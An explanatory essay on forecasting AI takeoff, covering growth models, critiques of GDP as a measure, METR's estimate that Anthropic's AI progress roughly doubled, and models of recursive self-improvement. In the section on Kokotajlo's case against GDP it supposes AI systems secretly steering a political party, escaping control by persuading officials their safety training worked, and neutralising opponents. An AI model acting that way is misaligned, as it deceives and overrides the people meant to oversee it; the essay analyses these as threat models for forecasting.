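In GATE, investment in chips and research increases effective compute, which the model converts into automation. More computation for training lets AI do a larger share of tasks, and more computation for running AI adds digital workers to each of those tasks. The automated work raises output, and society invests some of that output in better AI, which starts the cycle again. GATE also includes bottlenecks between tasks, and the user can change their strength.

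Empiricrafting's *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a sceptical review, notes that GATE's default settings give world growth of 23% in 2027. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* acknowledges that some of the model's predictions are unrealistic. For example, the default run immediately puts 20% of world output, or nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI. In the model, a single planner who knows what AI will be worth makes all the investment decisions. GATE also assumes that AI can replace workers in every task without extra equipment such as robots.

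*AI and Explosive Growth Redux* adds three kinds of friction to Epoch AI's model: investors are uncertain about AI, they ignore benefits that go to others, and displaced workers have trouble changing jobs. The modeled world economy still grows by 12% a year by the time AI has automated 40% of tasks, and growth still explodes around full automation.

GATE is cautious in that it leaves out progress in technologies other than AI. This is partly because including it would often produce hyperbolic growth, and the model's planner can't sensibly choose between plans that all yield infinite consumption. GATE's accelerating growth comes from more and better AI workers and the capital they use.

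Korinek and colleagues cover a shorter period. In their most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and output grows by 15% a year. AI speeds up research only slightly, because physical experiments limit the speedup and the model omits some of the feedback between research and automation. As a result, the model can't produce a singularity. The scenarios are illustrations without assigned probabilities.

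In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public to forecast American economic growth. The median respondent in every group expected growth of 2.5% by 2030. Experts expected around 4% even if AI overtook people at many cognitive and physical tasks.

| Projection | Growth per year | Doubling time at that rate |
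|---|---|---|
| AI continues the historical pattern, 2040 (Jones) | 2.3% | 30 years |
| Median forecast for 2030 (Karger and colleagues) | 2.5% | 28 years |
| Experts, if AI progress is rapid (Karger and colleagues) | About 4% | 18 years |
| All machines improve like computers, 2040 (Jones) | 13% | 5.7 years |
| GATE with frictions, 40% of tasks automated (Epoch AI) | 12% | 6.1 years |
| Extreme scenario for 2030 (Korinek and colleagues) | 15% | 5 years |
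| GATE's default settings, 2027 (Empiricrafting) | 23% | 3.3 years |
| Forecast for 2040 (Bayesian Investor) | At least 30% | 2.6 years or less |

Only the last two rows show growth fast enough for output to double in four years, and no row comes close to a one-year doubling. Most economic forecasts therefore describe a stage before Christiano's test could apply.

Karger and colleagues found that the experts disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how quickly AI would improve. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the split largely to economists taking weak links much more seriously than AI researchers do.

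### Kokotajlo's case against GDP

Kokotajlo thinks people rely too much on gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of output, when they discuss takeoff. He cares most about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Advances in AI would cause both that loss and faster growth, but each could come from different advances, and the effects could take different amounts of time to appear.

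Economic growth is likely to lag behind AI progress because companies have to design products, test them, build factories and compete with established firms. Taking power can be quicker, as when Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in about two years. Taking power may also require less AI. A system that cost a million dollars a day to run, or about 0.0004% of annual world output over a year, would be far too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but it could secretly direct a political party.

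Output might also stay flat because rival governments keep their best AI secret, or because persuasion by AI makes it much harder for people to agree on what to do. An AI that wanted to escape control might only have to convince officials that its safety training had worked and that the researchers who disagreed were paranoid.

Kokotajlo gives an example of each way the measures can conflict. In one, weaker AI is profitable and widely known, and several companies have similar systems. People take the risks seriously and have small accidents to learn from, so he would call the takeoff slow. But businesses need years to deploy the new technology, and by the time they do, AI is vastly better. World growth jumps from 3% a year to 300% with no period of 30% growth in between, which is a fast takeoff by Christiano's test.

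In the other example, a government takes over the country's largest computing centres and suddenly builds a human-level AI. The AI costs $10,000 per hour of thinking, so it barely affects the economy, but it is clever enough to neutralise its opponents. Output later doubles over four years before it first doubles over one year, so the takeoff counts as slow even though people lost control before growth accelerated.

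GDP can also miss large improvements in technology and the harm AI could do. If AI makes half the things people buy 10 times cheaper, the price of the whole basket falls by 45%. If it makes them 10,000 times cheaper, the price falls by almost 50%. The second change requires far better technology but adds little more to measured output, for the same reason that weak links hold back growth. The harm AI could do isn't limited in this way. Jones warns that weak links may slow AI's benefits while speeding up its risks, since breaking one link, such as the financial system, can cause great harm.

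Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, and other societies would already have found this very hard to reverse. Yet the industrial revolution is usually dated to about 1760, and growth in world output became dramatic only around 1850.

One critic replied that Europe's growth was already extraordinary by 1700, and supported this with population estimates.

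| Period | British population growth per year | World population growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1000–1500 | 0.14% | 0.09% |
| 1500–1700 | 0.39% | 0.18% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.76% | 0.41% |

Growth of 0.14% a year doubles a population in about 500 years. At that rate, the world's population would have grown about 4,000-fold from 5000 BC to AD 1000, whereas standard estimates are closer to 50-fold. On this view, anyone watching the leading countries would have seen the change coming.

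Kokotajlo answered that world output had grown faster than 0.14% a year in several earlier periods, including 0.23% around 900 and 0.47% around 1350. He argued that an observer could reasonably have dismissed the growth before 1700 as noise or recovery from disasters. The critic replied that a period as long as 1000 to 1500 includes both the disasters and the recovery, so recovery can't explain its high average growth. Kokotajlo accepted that the example supported his argument less than he had thought.

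The critic's evidence is about population, which is an imperfect guide to output, and all figures before 1800 are rough. But even if the critic is right, it is better to measure output in the leading countries, because world output reacted later. Kokotajlo agreed that output in the most advanced country is a better measure than world output. For AI, the equivalent would be output in the countries or companies that use it most.

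A more direct defence of Christiano's test is that AI could easily add trillions of dollars to the economy before it becomes superintelligent. A commenter on *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* makes this argument but expects transformative AI in the 2030s. If AI research is automated in 2027, as some November 2026 forecasts predict, businesses would have much less time to deploy weaker systems first. This would make a fast takeoff by Christiano's test more likely, even if AI ability improves smoothly.

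Regulation could have the same effect, as Yudkowsky argued. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* adds that such regulation would probably not keep AI out of safety research. Output would then barely change even though AI was already useful for making later systems safer. The post suggests looking for measures that would have shown computers replacing typists, which GDP did not.

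Kokotajlo considers the share prices of AI companies a much better measure than world GDP, though still not a great one. Investors can react to future profits years before factories or hospitals use the technology. But share prices also rise when investors are too optimistic, and they provide little information about AI that a government keeps secret. Kokotajlo would rather judge takeoff by what happens before the point of no return, including whether people get warnings from smaller accidents, whether they take the risks seriously, and whether several projects have similar abilities. These conditions can't be measured in a single unit, so a forecaster would have to estimate each one separately.

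## Defining and measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

Most forecasts of a fast takeoff depend on AI speeding up AI research, so making one requires a number for that speed-up. *AI 2027* uses the progress multiplier, which is the number of months a company would need without AI to make the progress it makes in one month with AI. If a company gets as far in four weeks as it would have in six weeks without AI, its multiplier is 1.5. The four weeks include all parts of the research, such as waiting for experiments to finish.

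In *AI 2027*, the multiplier applies only to progress in algorithms, which get more ability out of the same computing power. Companies also improve AI by training it with more computing power, and faster research doesn't speed up the supply of chips. If algorithms and computing power each contribute half of AI progress, a multiplier of 3 makes overall progress only twice as fast.

The multiplier compares a company's research speed in a given month with what it would have been that month without AI, not with its speed in an earlier year. If AI makes research twice as fast as it would otherwise be, but the remaining ideas are twice as hard to find, the multiplier is 2 even though progress is no faster than it used to be. Nobody can observe the same month without AI, so researchers either build up an estimate from how much AI helps with particular kinds of work, or look for a speed-up relative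 to the past and then estimate how much of it AI caused.

### Code, tasks and researchers

The share of code that AI writes is the easiest figure to collect. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in August that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production software, but that the company did not believe its research was moving twice as fast. Both can be true, because AI's share of the code can be much larger than the share of programmers' time it saves. If AI writes 80% of the lines, but those are routine lines that would have taken 20% of programmers' time, it saves at most 20% of their time. AI might also write code that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write. If programmers write the same 100 lines a day as before and AI adds 400 lines of extra tests, AI's share is 80% but the programmers are no faster.

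Another common figure is the time AI saves on a task. METR measured this between February and June 2025 by having experienced open-source developers do some tasks with AI and others without. The developers took about 20% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them faster. METR started a larger experiment with newer tools that August, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (METR, 2026) describes the data as unreliable. Many developers stayed out of the experiment because they no longer wanted to work without AI. Those who gain most from AI have the most reason to stay out, so the data probably understate its effect.

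Uplift is how much more a researcher gets done with AI than without it, across the whole job. Companies usually estimate it by asking their staff. Anthropic reported an uplift of about 4x from its model Claude Mythos, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks what the survey question was and how long people spent answering it. According to the post's full title, a real fourfold gain would "radically shorten" its author's timelines. METR (2026) criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. METR's earlier research had found that people answer such questions inaccurately.

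Redwood Research would rather have Anthropic's leaders estimate "serial labor acceleration", or how many times faster the researchers are effectively working. Someone who thinks, reads and types ten times as fast can finish ten steps in the time one used to take, even if each step depends on the last, which ten people at normal speed can't do. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have matched a tenfold uplift by hiring any number of people.

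### From faster coding to faster progress

Even a large speed-up in coding has a much smaller effect on AI progress, because coding is only part of the job. If it takes a share p of researchers' time and AI makes it s times as fast, the researchers' overall uplift is

u = 1 / (1 − p + p/s).

For example, if coding takes 40% of researchers' time and becomes 10 times as fast, the uplift is 1 / (0.6 + 0.04), or about 1.56. Instant coding would raise it only to about 1.67.

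Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple and widely used model, the pace at which algorithms improve is proportional to u^α. The exponent α is between 0 and 1 and measures how much the pace depends on researchers' work rather than on experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter about equally, so α is 0.5. Researchers who work four times as fast (u = 4) then improve algorithms twice as fast.

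If better algorithms account for a share w of AI progress, and computing power keeps growing as before, then

overall speed-up = 1 − w + w × u^α.

The table uses α = 0.5 and w = 0.5.

| What AI speeds up | Uplift | Progress in algorithms | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (40% of the job), 10 times | 1.56 | 1.25 times as fast | 1.13 times as fast |
| Coding, without limit | 1.67 | 1.29 | 1.15 |
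| All research work, 5 times | 5 | 2.24 | 1.62 |
| All research work, 10 times | 10 | 3.16 | 2.08 |

A company could therefore truthfully say that AI had made its programmers ten times as fast at coding, even if its AI was improving only 13% faster.

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, uses this kind of bottleneck to interpret how much code a company produces. If all research needs coding and other work in fixed proportions, the company can produce only so much useful code, however quickly AI writes it. A commenter on Kwa's post considers a case where researchers originally spent half their time on other work. If coding becomes instant and they spend all their time on that other work, they can at most double their output, so they need only twice as much code. If a company's code output rises far more than that, either the other work isn't such a strict bottleneck or much of the extra code is worth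 less. The company might write code to test many more product ideas but find good ones about as often as before. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the model's assumptions.

### How much uplift doubles the pace

Forecasters disagree about how much faster researchers have to work for AI progress to go twice as fast. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has guessed about 5 times. The AI Futures Project's figure is about 8 times, and Anthropic has claimed that it would take far more.

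The disagreement is partly about α, but some of it could come from the word "progress", which may mean progress in algorithms or AI progress as a whole. The table gives the α that each conversion implies under each meaning. The last row is an invented example of a much higher requirement.

| Uplift needed to double progress | α if "progress" means algorithms only | α if it means all AI progress, half of it from algorithms |
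|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| 8 times | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| 40 times | 0.19 | 0.30 |

Changing the definition of progress affects α more than switching from Greenblatt's figure to the AI Futures Project's, so it helps to check what each forecaster means by progress before comparing these conversions.

The formula may also overstate AI's effect, because it assumes that enough labour can make up for any shortage of experiments. In economists' weak-link models, this isn't possible when the elasticity of substitution between the two is below 1. If the elasticity is 0.5, and labour and experiments start out equally important, infinitely fast researchers would only double the pace of algorithmic progress. If algorithms account for half of overall progress, overall progress would then be at most 1.5 times as fast. Good evidence that AI has doubled the overall pace would therefore count against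 such a strict bottleneck.

### Finding a change in a trend

Looking for that evidence requires comparing recent progress with a baseline period, and the choice of baseline can decide the result. Suppose an index rises by 8, 6, 4 and then 12 points over four consecutive half-years. The last gain is 1.5 times the largest earlier gain, twice the average and 3 times the smallest.

The usual test for acceleration fits one straight line to the data before some date and a steeper one after it, choosing the date that gives the best fit. The speed-up is the later slope divided by the earlier one. Epoch AI applied this test to four years of the best ECI scores. Scores grew almost twice as fast in the last two years as in the two before, with a 90% acceleration in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizons accelerated by 40% in October 2024.

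A curve with a break has more adjustable parameters than a straight line, so it will usually fit past data better even if the trend did not change. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* therefore tests eight kinds of curve on data that was not used to fit them. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early results, checked its predictions for the next six months, then added another result and repeated the process. For the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests, the best predictions came from two separate lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep.

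A one-time jump and a steeper slope have different implications for takeoff. If a new method adds 10 points once and progress then returns to its old pace, growth measured across the jump will look faster even though the speed-up is over. Epoch AI found both a jump and a lasting change, but several smoothly accelerating curves predicted the data almost as well, so the exact speed-up remains uncertain.

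Epoch AI found no acceleration on its fourth measure, WeirdML, in which models get five attempts to write working code and can't use outside tools. It had only about a year of earlier data for this test, so it could easily have missed a change. But the other three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers automatically and developers can train reasoning models most easily. Progress on other work may not have accelerated as much.

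Faster AI progress does not necessarily mean that AI is improving itself. AI did little of the research in 2024, so this first acceleration is better explained by a new way of training models, developed mostly by people. The next acceleration might also come from a human idea.

Faster growth in computing power could have the same effect. If a company increases its training compute fourfold and the efficiency of its methods threefold each year, its effective compute grows twelvefold a year. If it instead increases training compute tenfold a year, effective compute grows thirtyfold a year, and progress on a logarithmic scale is 1.37 times as fast, with no contribution from AI. An investigator must therefore check for changes in computing power, hiring and training methods before crediting AI with the speedup.

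Growth can also appear to accelerate when faster-growing companies make up more of the total. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) reports that leading AI companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rises, the overall growth rate moves towards tenfold even if neither company speeds up.

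### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had the chance to apply these checks inside a company when it studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the work but no payment.

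METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that most but not all of the METR team held this view.

The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only uncertainty about each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most fitted the data about equally well.

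| METR's analysis | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |

METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or its models may be less specialised for benchmarks than its competitors' are. If the first is right, part of Anthropic's apparent acceleration comes from underestimating how capable its earlier models were.

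METR's data included models that Anthropic had not released. METR dated each model by when most Anthropic employees could use it, to put released and unreleased models on the same timeline. Mowshowitz points out that the data from released models alone could be explained by a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived. Including the newer internal models makes a lasting change of pace look more likely, and it raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR had to rely on Anthropic's records for the unreleased models because it neither asked for nor received access to them.

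METR's baseline begins at almost the same time as the acceleration Epoch AI found in 2024, so the new speed-up comes on top of the faster pace of the reasoning-model period. If Anthropic's index and Epoch AI's were interchangeable, two successive 1.9-fold increases would make progress about 3.6 times as fast as in 2022 and 2023.

Determining the cause was harder than finding the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest cause.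 Anthropic's staff did not agree on the cause.

If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI has made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, not 1.8 times. Other factors alone would have raised the pace to 1.2 times its old level, and AI raised it from 1.2 to 2. Lifland and colleagues also calculated a figure of about 1.7.

METR also found that AI working alone could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life". Most of the speed-up has therefore come from AI helping people. Because METR studied tasks with clear answers, the speed-up may be smaller in open-ended work.

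Outsiders cannot fully check any of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, because it could help other developers go faster. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. The published benchmark results are good evidence of some acceleration. The 80% figure is much weaker public evidence, because readers cannot see most of the data behind it or any calculation.

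### Anthropic's threshold

Besides informing forecasts, METR's findings help show whether Anthropic has reached the threshold in its safety policy. The threshold is AI progress at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to it, which the policy distinguishes from doubling researchers' productivity. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company could also meet the threshold by building a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

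A doubling counts only if progress is also twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. AI must plausibly have caused a substantial part of the doubling, and even more acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues.

METR's assessment supports the last two conditions. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, and Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. The doubling is less certain. If we treat METR's confidence interval as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is roughly a 40% chance that the benchmark speed-up is above 2. METR's baseline might also be too low. The policy requires comparison with the fastest sustained pace, but Brinsa notes that Anthropic progressed relatively slowly for a while before late 2025, which lowers the average for the baseline period.

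In the public risk report for its August assessment, Anthropic said that leading indicators pointed to acceleration of less than a factor of 2, which put it below the threshold. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the overall acceleration exceeded 2. With this much uncertainty, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless, but it determined which side of the threshold Anthropic reported. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

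| Date in 2026 | Source | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | Acceleration of less than 2 |
| 2 November | Anthropic's amended securities filing | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR's review of the August report | It had plausibly met the threshold by 15 July |
| 6 November | Cotra | It appears to have met the threshold already |
| 9 November | Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
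| 10 November | Anthropic's second amended filing | It has met the threshold, based on expectations |

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic also leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not yet reached the threshold. Cotra was judging a later period, with METR's estimate of about twice the old pace, and had not seen the unredacted report.

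The evidence up to October better supports the view that Anthropic was close to the threshold than that it had definitely passed it. But the policy lets Anthropic act on what it expects, and a doubling is easy to expect when progress is 1.9 times the old pace with no obvious bottleneck. Its declaration on 10 November was therefore reasonable, even though the company had said a day earlier that its newest model did not meet the threshold. That earlier statement was about one model, whereas the declaration was about future models and overall progress.

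It makes sense to count expectations because by the time a benchmark trend shows faster progress, the research behind it is already finished. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it happened, and a week later it added that this had already occurred. But outsiders would need the company's forecasts to check its judgement, and Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them or when.

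Meeting the threshold does not make Anthropic stop or slow its research. According to Zinner, the company's plans for this stage include recording important AI development activity and using AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. Anthropic said on 10 November that it was still evaluating the implications.

### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra uses METR's result to infer researchers' uplift from faster progress. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. In the formula above, 2.5 corresponds to algorithms providing two thirds of earlier progress, and 3 to their providing half. Cotra widens the range to 2 to 3 times because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain. If labour and experiments are equally important, the uplift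 is the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or about 4 to 9 times.

The uplift needed today may be higher still, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. In a simple example that ignores experiments, suppose a company used to double its research labour every year to keep progress steady. At twice the pace, it gets through two years' worth of ideas each year, so its labour has to quadruple each year. If headcount still only doubles each year, the uplift from AI has to double each year too. Cotra's best guess for the current uplift, after several months of accelerated progress, is about 10 times.

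This is close to what Anthropic's staff reported. In informal Slack polls, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast in October. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, since staff voted with emoji reactions. The agreement with Cotra's estimate isn't strong support either, because small changes in the assumptions produce very different answers. If algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast and α is between 0.4 and 0.6, the uplift at the start of the acceleration could be anywhere from about 3 to 16 times.

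Cotra argues that better AI could speed up researchers further, and that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. The calculation behind the current uplift doesn't establish that the acceleration will compound. That depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find and how much each improvement in AI helps with the next one. But the current uplift surprised forecasters. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

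### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

In contrast, Google DeepMind's own index showed no significant speed-up in the company's AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but Google DeepMind credited this to more computing power and investment. An outsider who saw only the score might have wrongly attributed it to AI speeding up research.

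In an interview that The News International published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement, by which he meant AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. The situation may have changed since the October report, or he may have been speaking loosely. Both statements could also be accurate. If research had become 1.5 times as hard and AI made it 1.5 times as productive, Google DeepMind would see steady progress on its index, but progress would be a third slower without AI. A steady trend therefore doesn't prove that the progress multiplier is 1.

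OpenAI has published more about what its AI can do than about how fast it is improving. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), it estimated that in October its agents completed, without human help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 25% for writing code that serves models to users to 79% for monitoring training runs. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a 250-day working year.

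The bottleneck formula gives a rough estimate of the speedup if AI took over 46% of all research work and people spent their time on the rest. People's uplift would be 1 / 0.54, or about 1.85. If labour and experiments were equally important, algorithms would improve 1.36 times as fast. If algorithms accounted for half of overall progress, that progress would be 1.18 times as fast. The same calculation for March gives 1.07.

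Even these modest results depend on generous assumptions about OpenAI's figures. Researchers choose which tasks to give to AI, and they probably keep many of the hardest ones. They also have to check the results and redo failed work. But the calculation leaves out the help AI gives on tasks it can't finish alone, and experiments that researchers wouldn't have tried without it. OpenAI could make a better estimate by measuring how researchers spend the time that AI saves, and whether its models improve faster than before.

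## Modelling whether acceleration sustains itself

AI can speed up research without causing an intelligence explosion. If AI doubles the pace of progress once and new ideas then get harder to find, the pace falls again. Acceleration sustains itself only if each improvement in AI speeds up research by more than the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slows it down. Most researchers study this with a model that economists first developed for technology in general.

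### The standard model

In the version that Chan and colleagues use, progress in AI software is

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ.

A is the quality of the software, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. E is research labour, the number of human and AI researchers adjusted for how much each gets done. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, doubling E doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling E makes progress only 1.4 times as fast, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

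Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate = E^λ / A^β.

If a company keeps the same number of human researchers, E stays constant while A rises, so growth slows down. With full automation, better software also provides more research labour. For example, if AI needs half as much computation to do the same work, the company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same computers. E is then proportional to A, or E = kA, and

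growth rate = k^λ × A^(λ − β).

The growth rate rises with A only if λ is greater than β. Researchers usually write this condition as r = λ/β > 1, where r is the returns to research effort. The table shows how the growth rate changes when software quality doubles, with β set to 1.

| λ | r | Effect of doubled labour | Effect of harder ideas | New growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.62 times | 0.5 times | 0.81 times the old one |
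| 1 | 1 | 2 times | 0.5 times | Unchanged |
| 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.64 times | 0.5 times | 1.32 times the old one |

In the top row, AI keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last. Good (1965) inferred an intelligence explosion directly from machines that design better machines. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that the explosion may not follow if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough.

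They also use "intelligence explosion" more narrowly than Chan and colleagues do, reserving it for AI capabilities that become infinite in finite time. A hundredfold acceleration that then levelled off would not count.

### A tenfold pace after 17 months

Chan and colleagues set λ to 1.40 and β to 1.01, so r is about 1.39. The difference between λ and β is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. This is why each doubling in their scenario takes about 76% as long as the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, which is roughly how often better software has been halving the computation needed to train a given AI. The time for n doublings is then

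4.5 × (1 − 0.76^n) / (1 − 0.76) months.

| Doublings | Software quality | Months since the start | Pace compared with the start | Doubling time at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4.5 months |
| 3 | 8 | 10.5 | 2.3 times | 2 months |
| 6 | 64 | 15.1 | 5.2 times | 26 days |
| 9 | 512 | 17.2 | 12 times | 12 days |
| 12 | 4,096 | 18.1 | 27 times | 5 days |

The pace passes ten times its starting value after about 17 months. As n grows, 0.76^n shrinks towards zero, so the total time approaches 4.5 / 0.24, or about 19 months, at which point software quality becomes infinite.

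The model must break down before then, and it looks doubtful even earlier. By the ninth doubling, companies would have to double software quality every 12 days, but training a new AI model can take them three months or more. They could avoid some of this delay by repeatedly improving an existing AI model, but nobody knows how much progress that would allow.

Making software improve ten times as fast also doesn't necessarily make AI as a whole progress ten times as fast. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that better software accounts for half of recent AI progress and more computing power for the other half. If computing power stops growing and software improves ten times as fast, overall progress is only five times as fast. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about ten weeks, instead of the five that Chan and colleagues calculate.

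The ratio r determines whether progress accelerates, and the difference between λ and β determines how quickly. If λ were 1 and β were 0.72, r would still be about 1.39, but reaching the tenfold pace would take 23 months instead of 17. The 17-month figure therefore depends on a λ of 1.40, which is surprisingly high. At that value, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas economists normally assume that λ is at most 1.

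### Where the estimates of r come from

Chan and colleagues took their numbers from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), an Epoch AI analysis. If research effort and software quality both grow steadily, r is the number of times quality doubles for each doubling of effort. For example, if effort doubles three times while quality doubles four times, r is 4/3, or about 1.33.

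Ho and Whitfill measured effort by the number of papers published in a field, and quality by how much less computation or data AI needed to reach the same performance.

| Field | Central estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning | About 1.2 | 0.38 to 2.71 |

All three central estimates are above 1, but two of the intervals include values below 1, at which progress would slow down. An earlier estimate for computer chess was 0.83, with an interval from 0.53 to 1.12.

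Counting papers is a poor way to measure research effort. For example, language models rely on residual connections, an idea inspired by work in computer vision, but a count of papers on language omits that work. Including outside fields could raise the estimate of r if their research effort has grown more slowly, because the same progress would then have come from less growth in effort.

Ho and Whitfill also estimated r from the growth of staff and computing power at OpenAI since late 2022. Staff grew at a rate of about 0.85 a year and computing power at about 1.3, on a logarithmic scale where 0.69 means doubling every year. Computing power received about two thirds of the weight, so total research input grew at about 1.15. Software efficiency grew at about 1.1, which puts r at about 0.96, just below 1, whereas the estimate from papers on language models is well above 1.

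The estimates also come from a period when companies were rapidly increasing their computing power. Suppose a new design makes small models twice as efficient and large ones ten times as efficient. If companies start training larger models at the same time, researchers may credit the whole tenfold improvement to software, even though it also depended on more computing power. Chan and colleagues warn that r would be lower than historical data suggest if computing power stopped growing.

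This could be a large effect. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older types of AI with and without particular innovations, and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Most of it came from changes that work better at larger scales. Only about a 2.6-fold gain, or 9% a year, was independent of scale. Dividing that rate by the growth rate of OpenAI's staff would give an r of 0.1. That is probably too pessimistic, since a company with a fixed but large amount of computing power could find improvements that work well at its scale.

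Other problems could make the estimates too low. Most of the estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, such as better reinforcement learning and tools. They also treat smarter AI as equivalent to more researchers, although one brilliant researcher might achieve something that no number of mediocre ones could.

The formula itself may fail when research labour grows very quickly. If full automation takes a company from thousands of researchers to the equivalent of millions, research labour rises a thousandfold. With λ at 1.40, the formula then predicts progress almost 16,000 times as fast, so software quality would double every 12 minutes. Even with λ at 1, it would double about every three hours.

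Nobody could run the necessary experiments that quickly. Ho and Whitfill note that the standard model has no firm limit on how much research can happen at once. The economist Philip Trammell has proposed a version in which the current quality of the software limits what extra researchers can contribute, but its parameters are harder to estimate. The 17-month example avoids this absurd result by starting from today's pace, so it also leaves out any immediate speed-up from automation.

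### Computing power for experiments

The discussion so far has treated research labour as the only input. If computing power for experiments stays fixed while the number of AI researchers grows, progress depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Researchers might choose experiments more carefully or learn more from small ones. But they might also have many promising ideas without enough computing power to find out which work.

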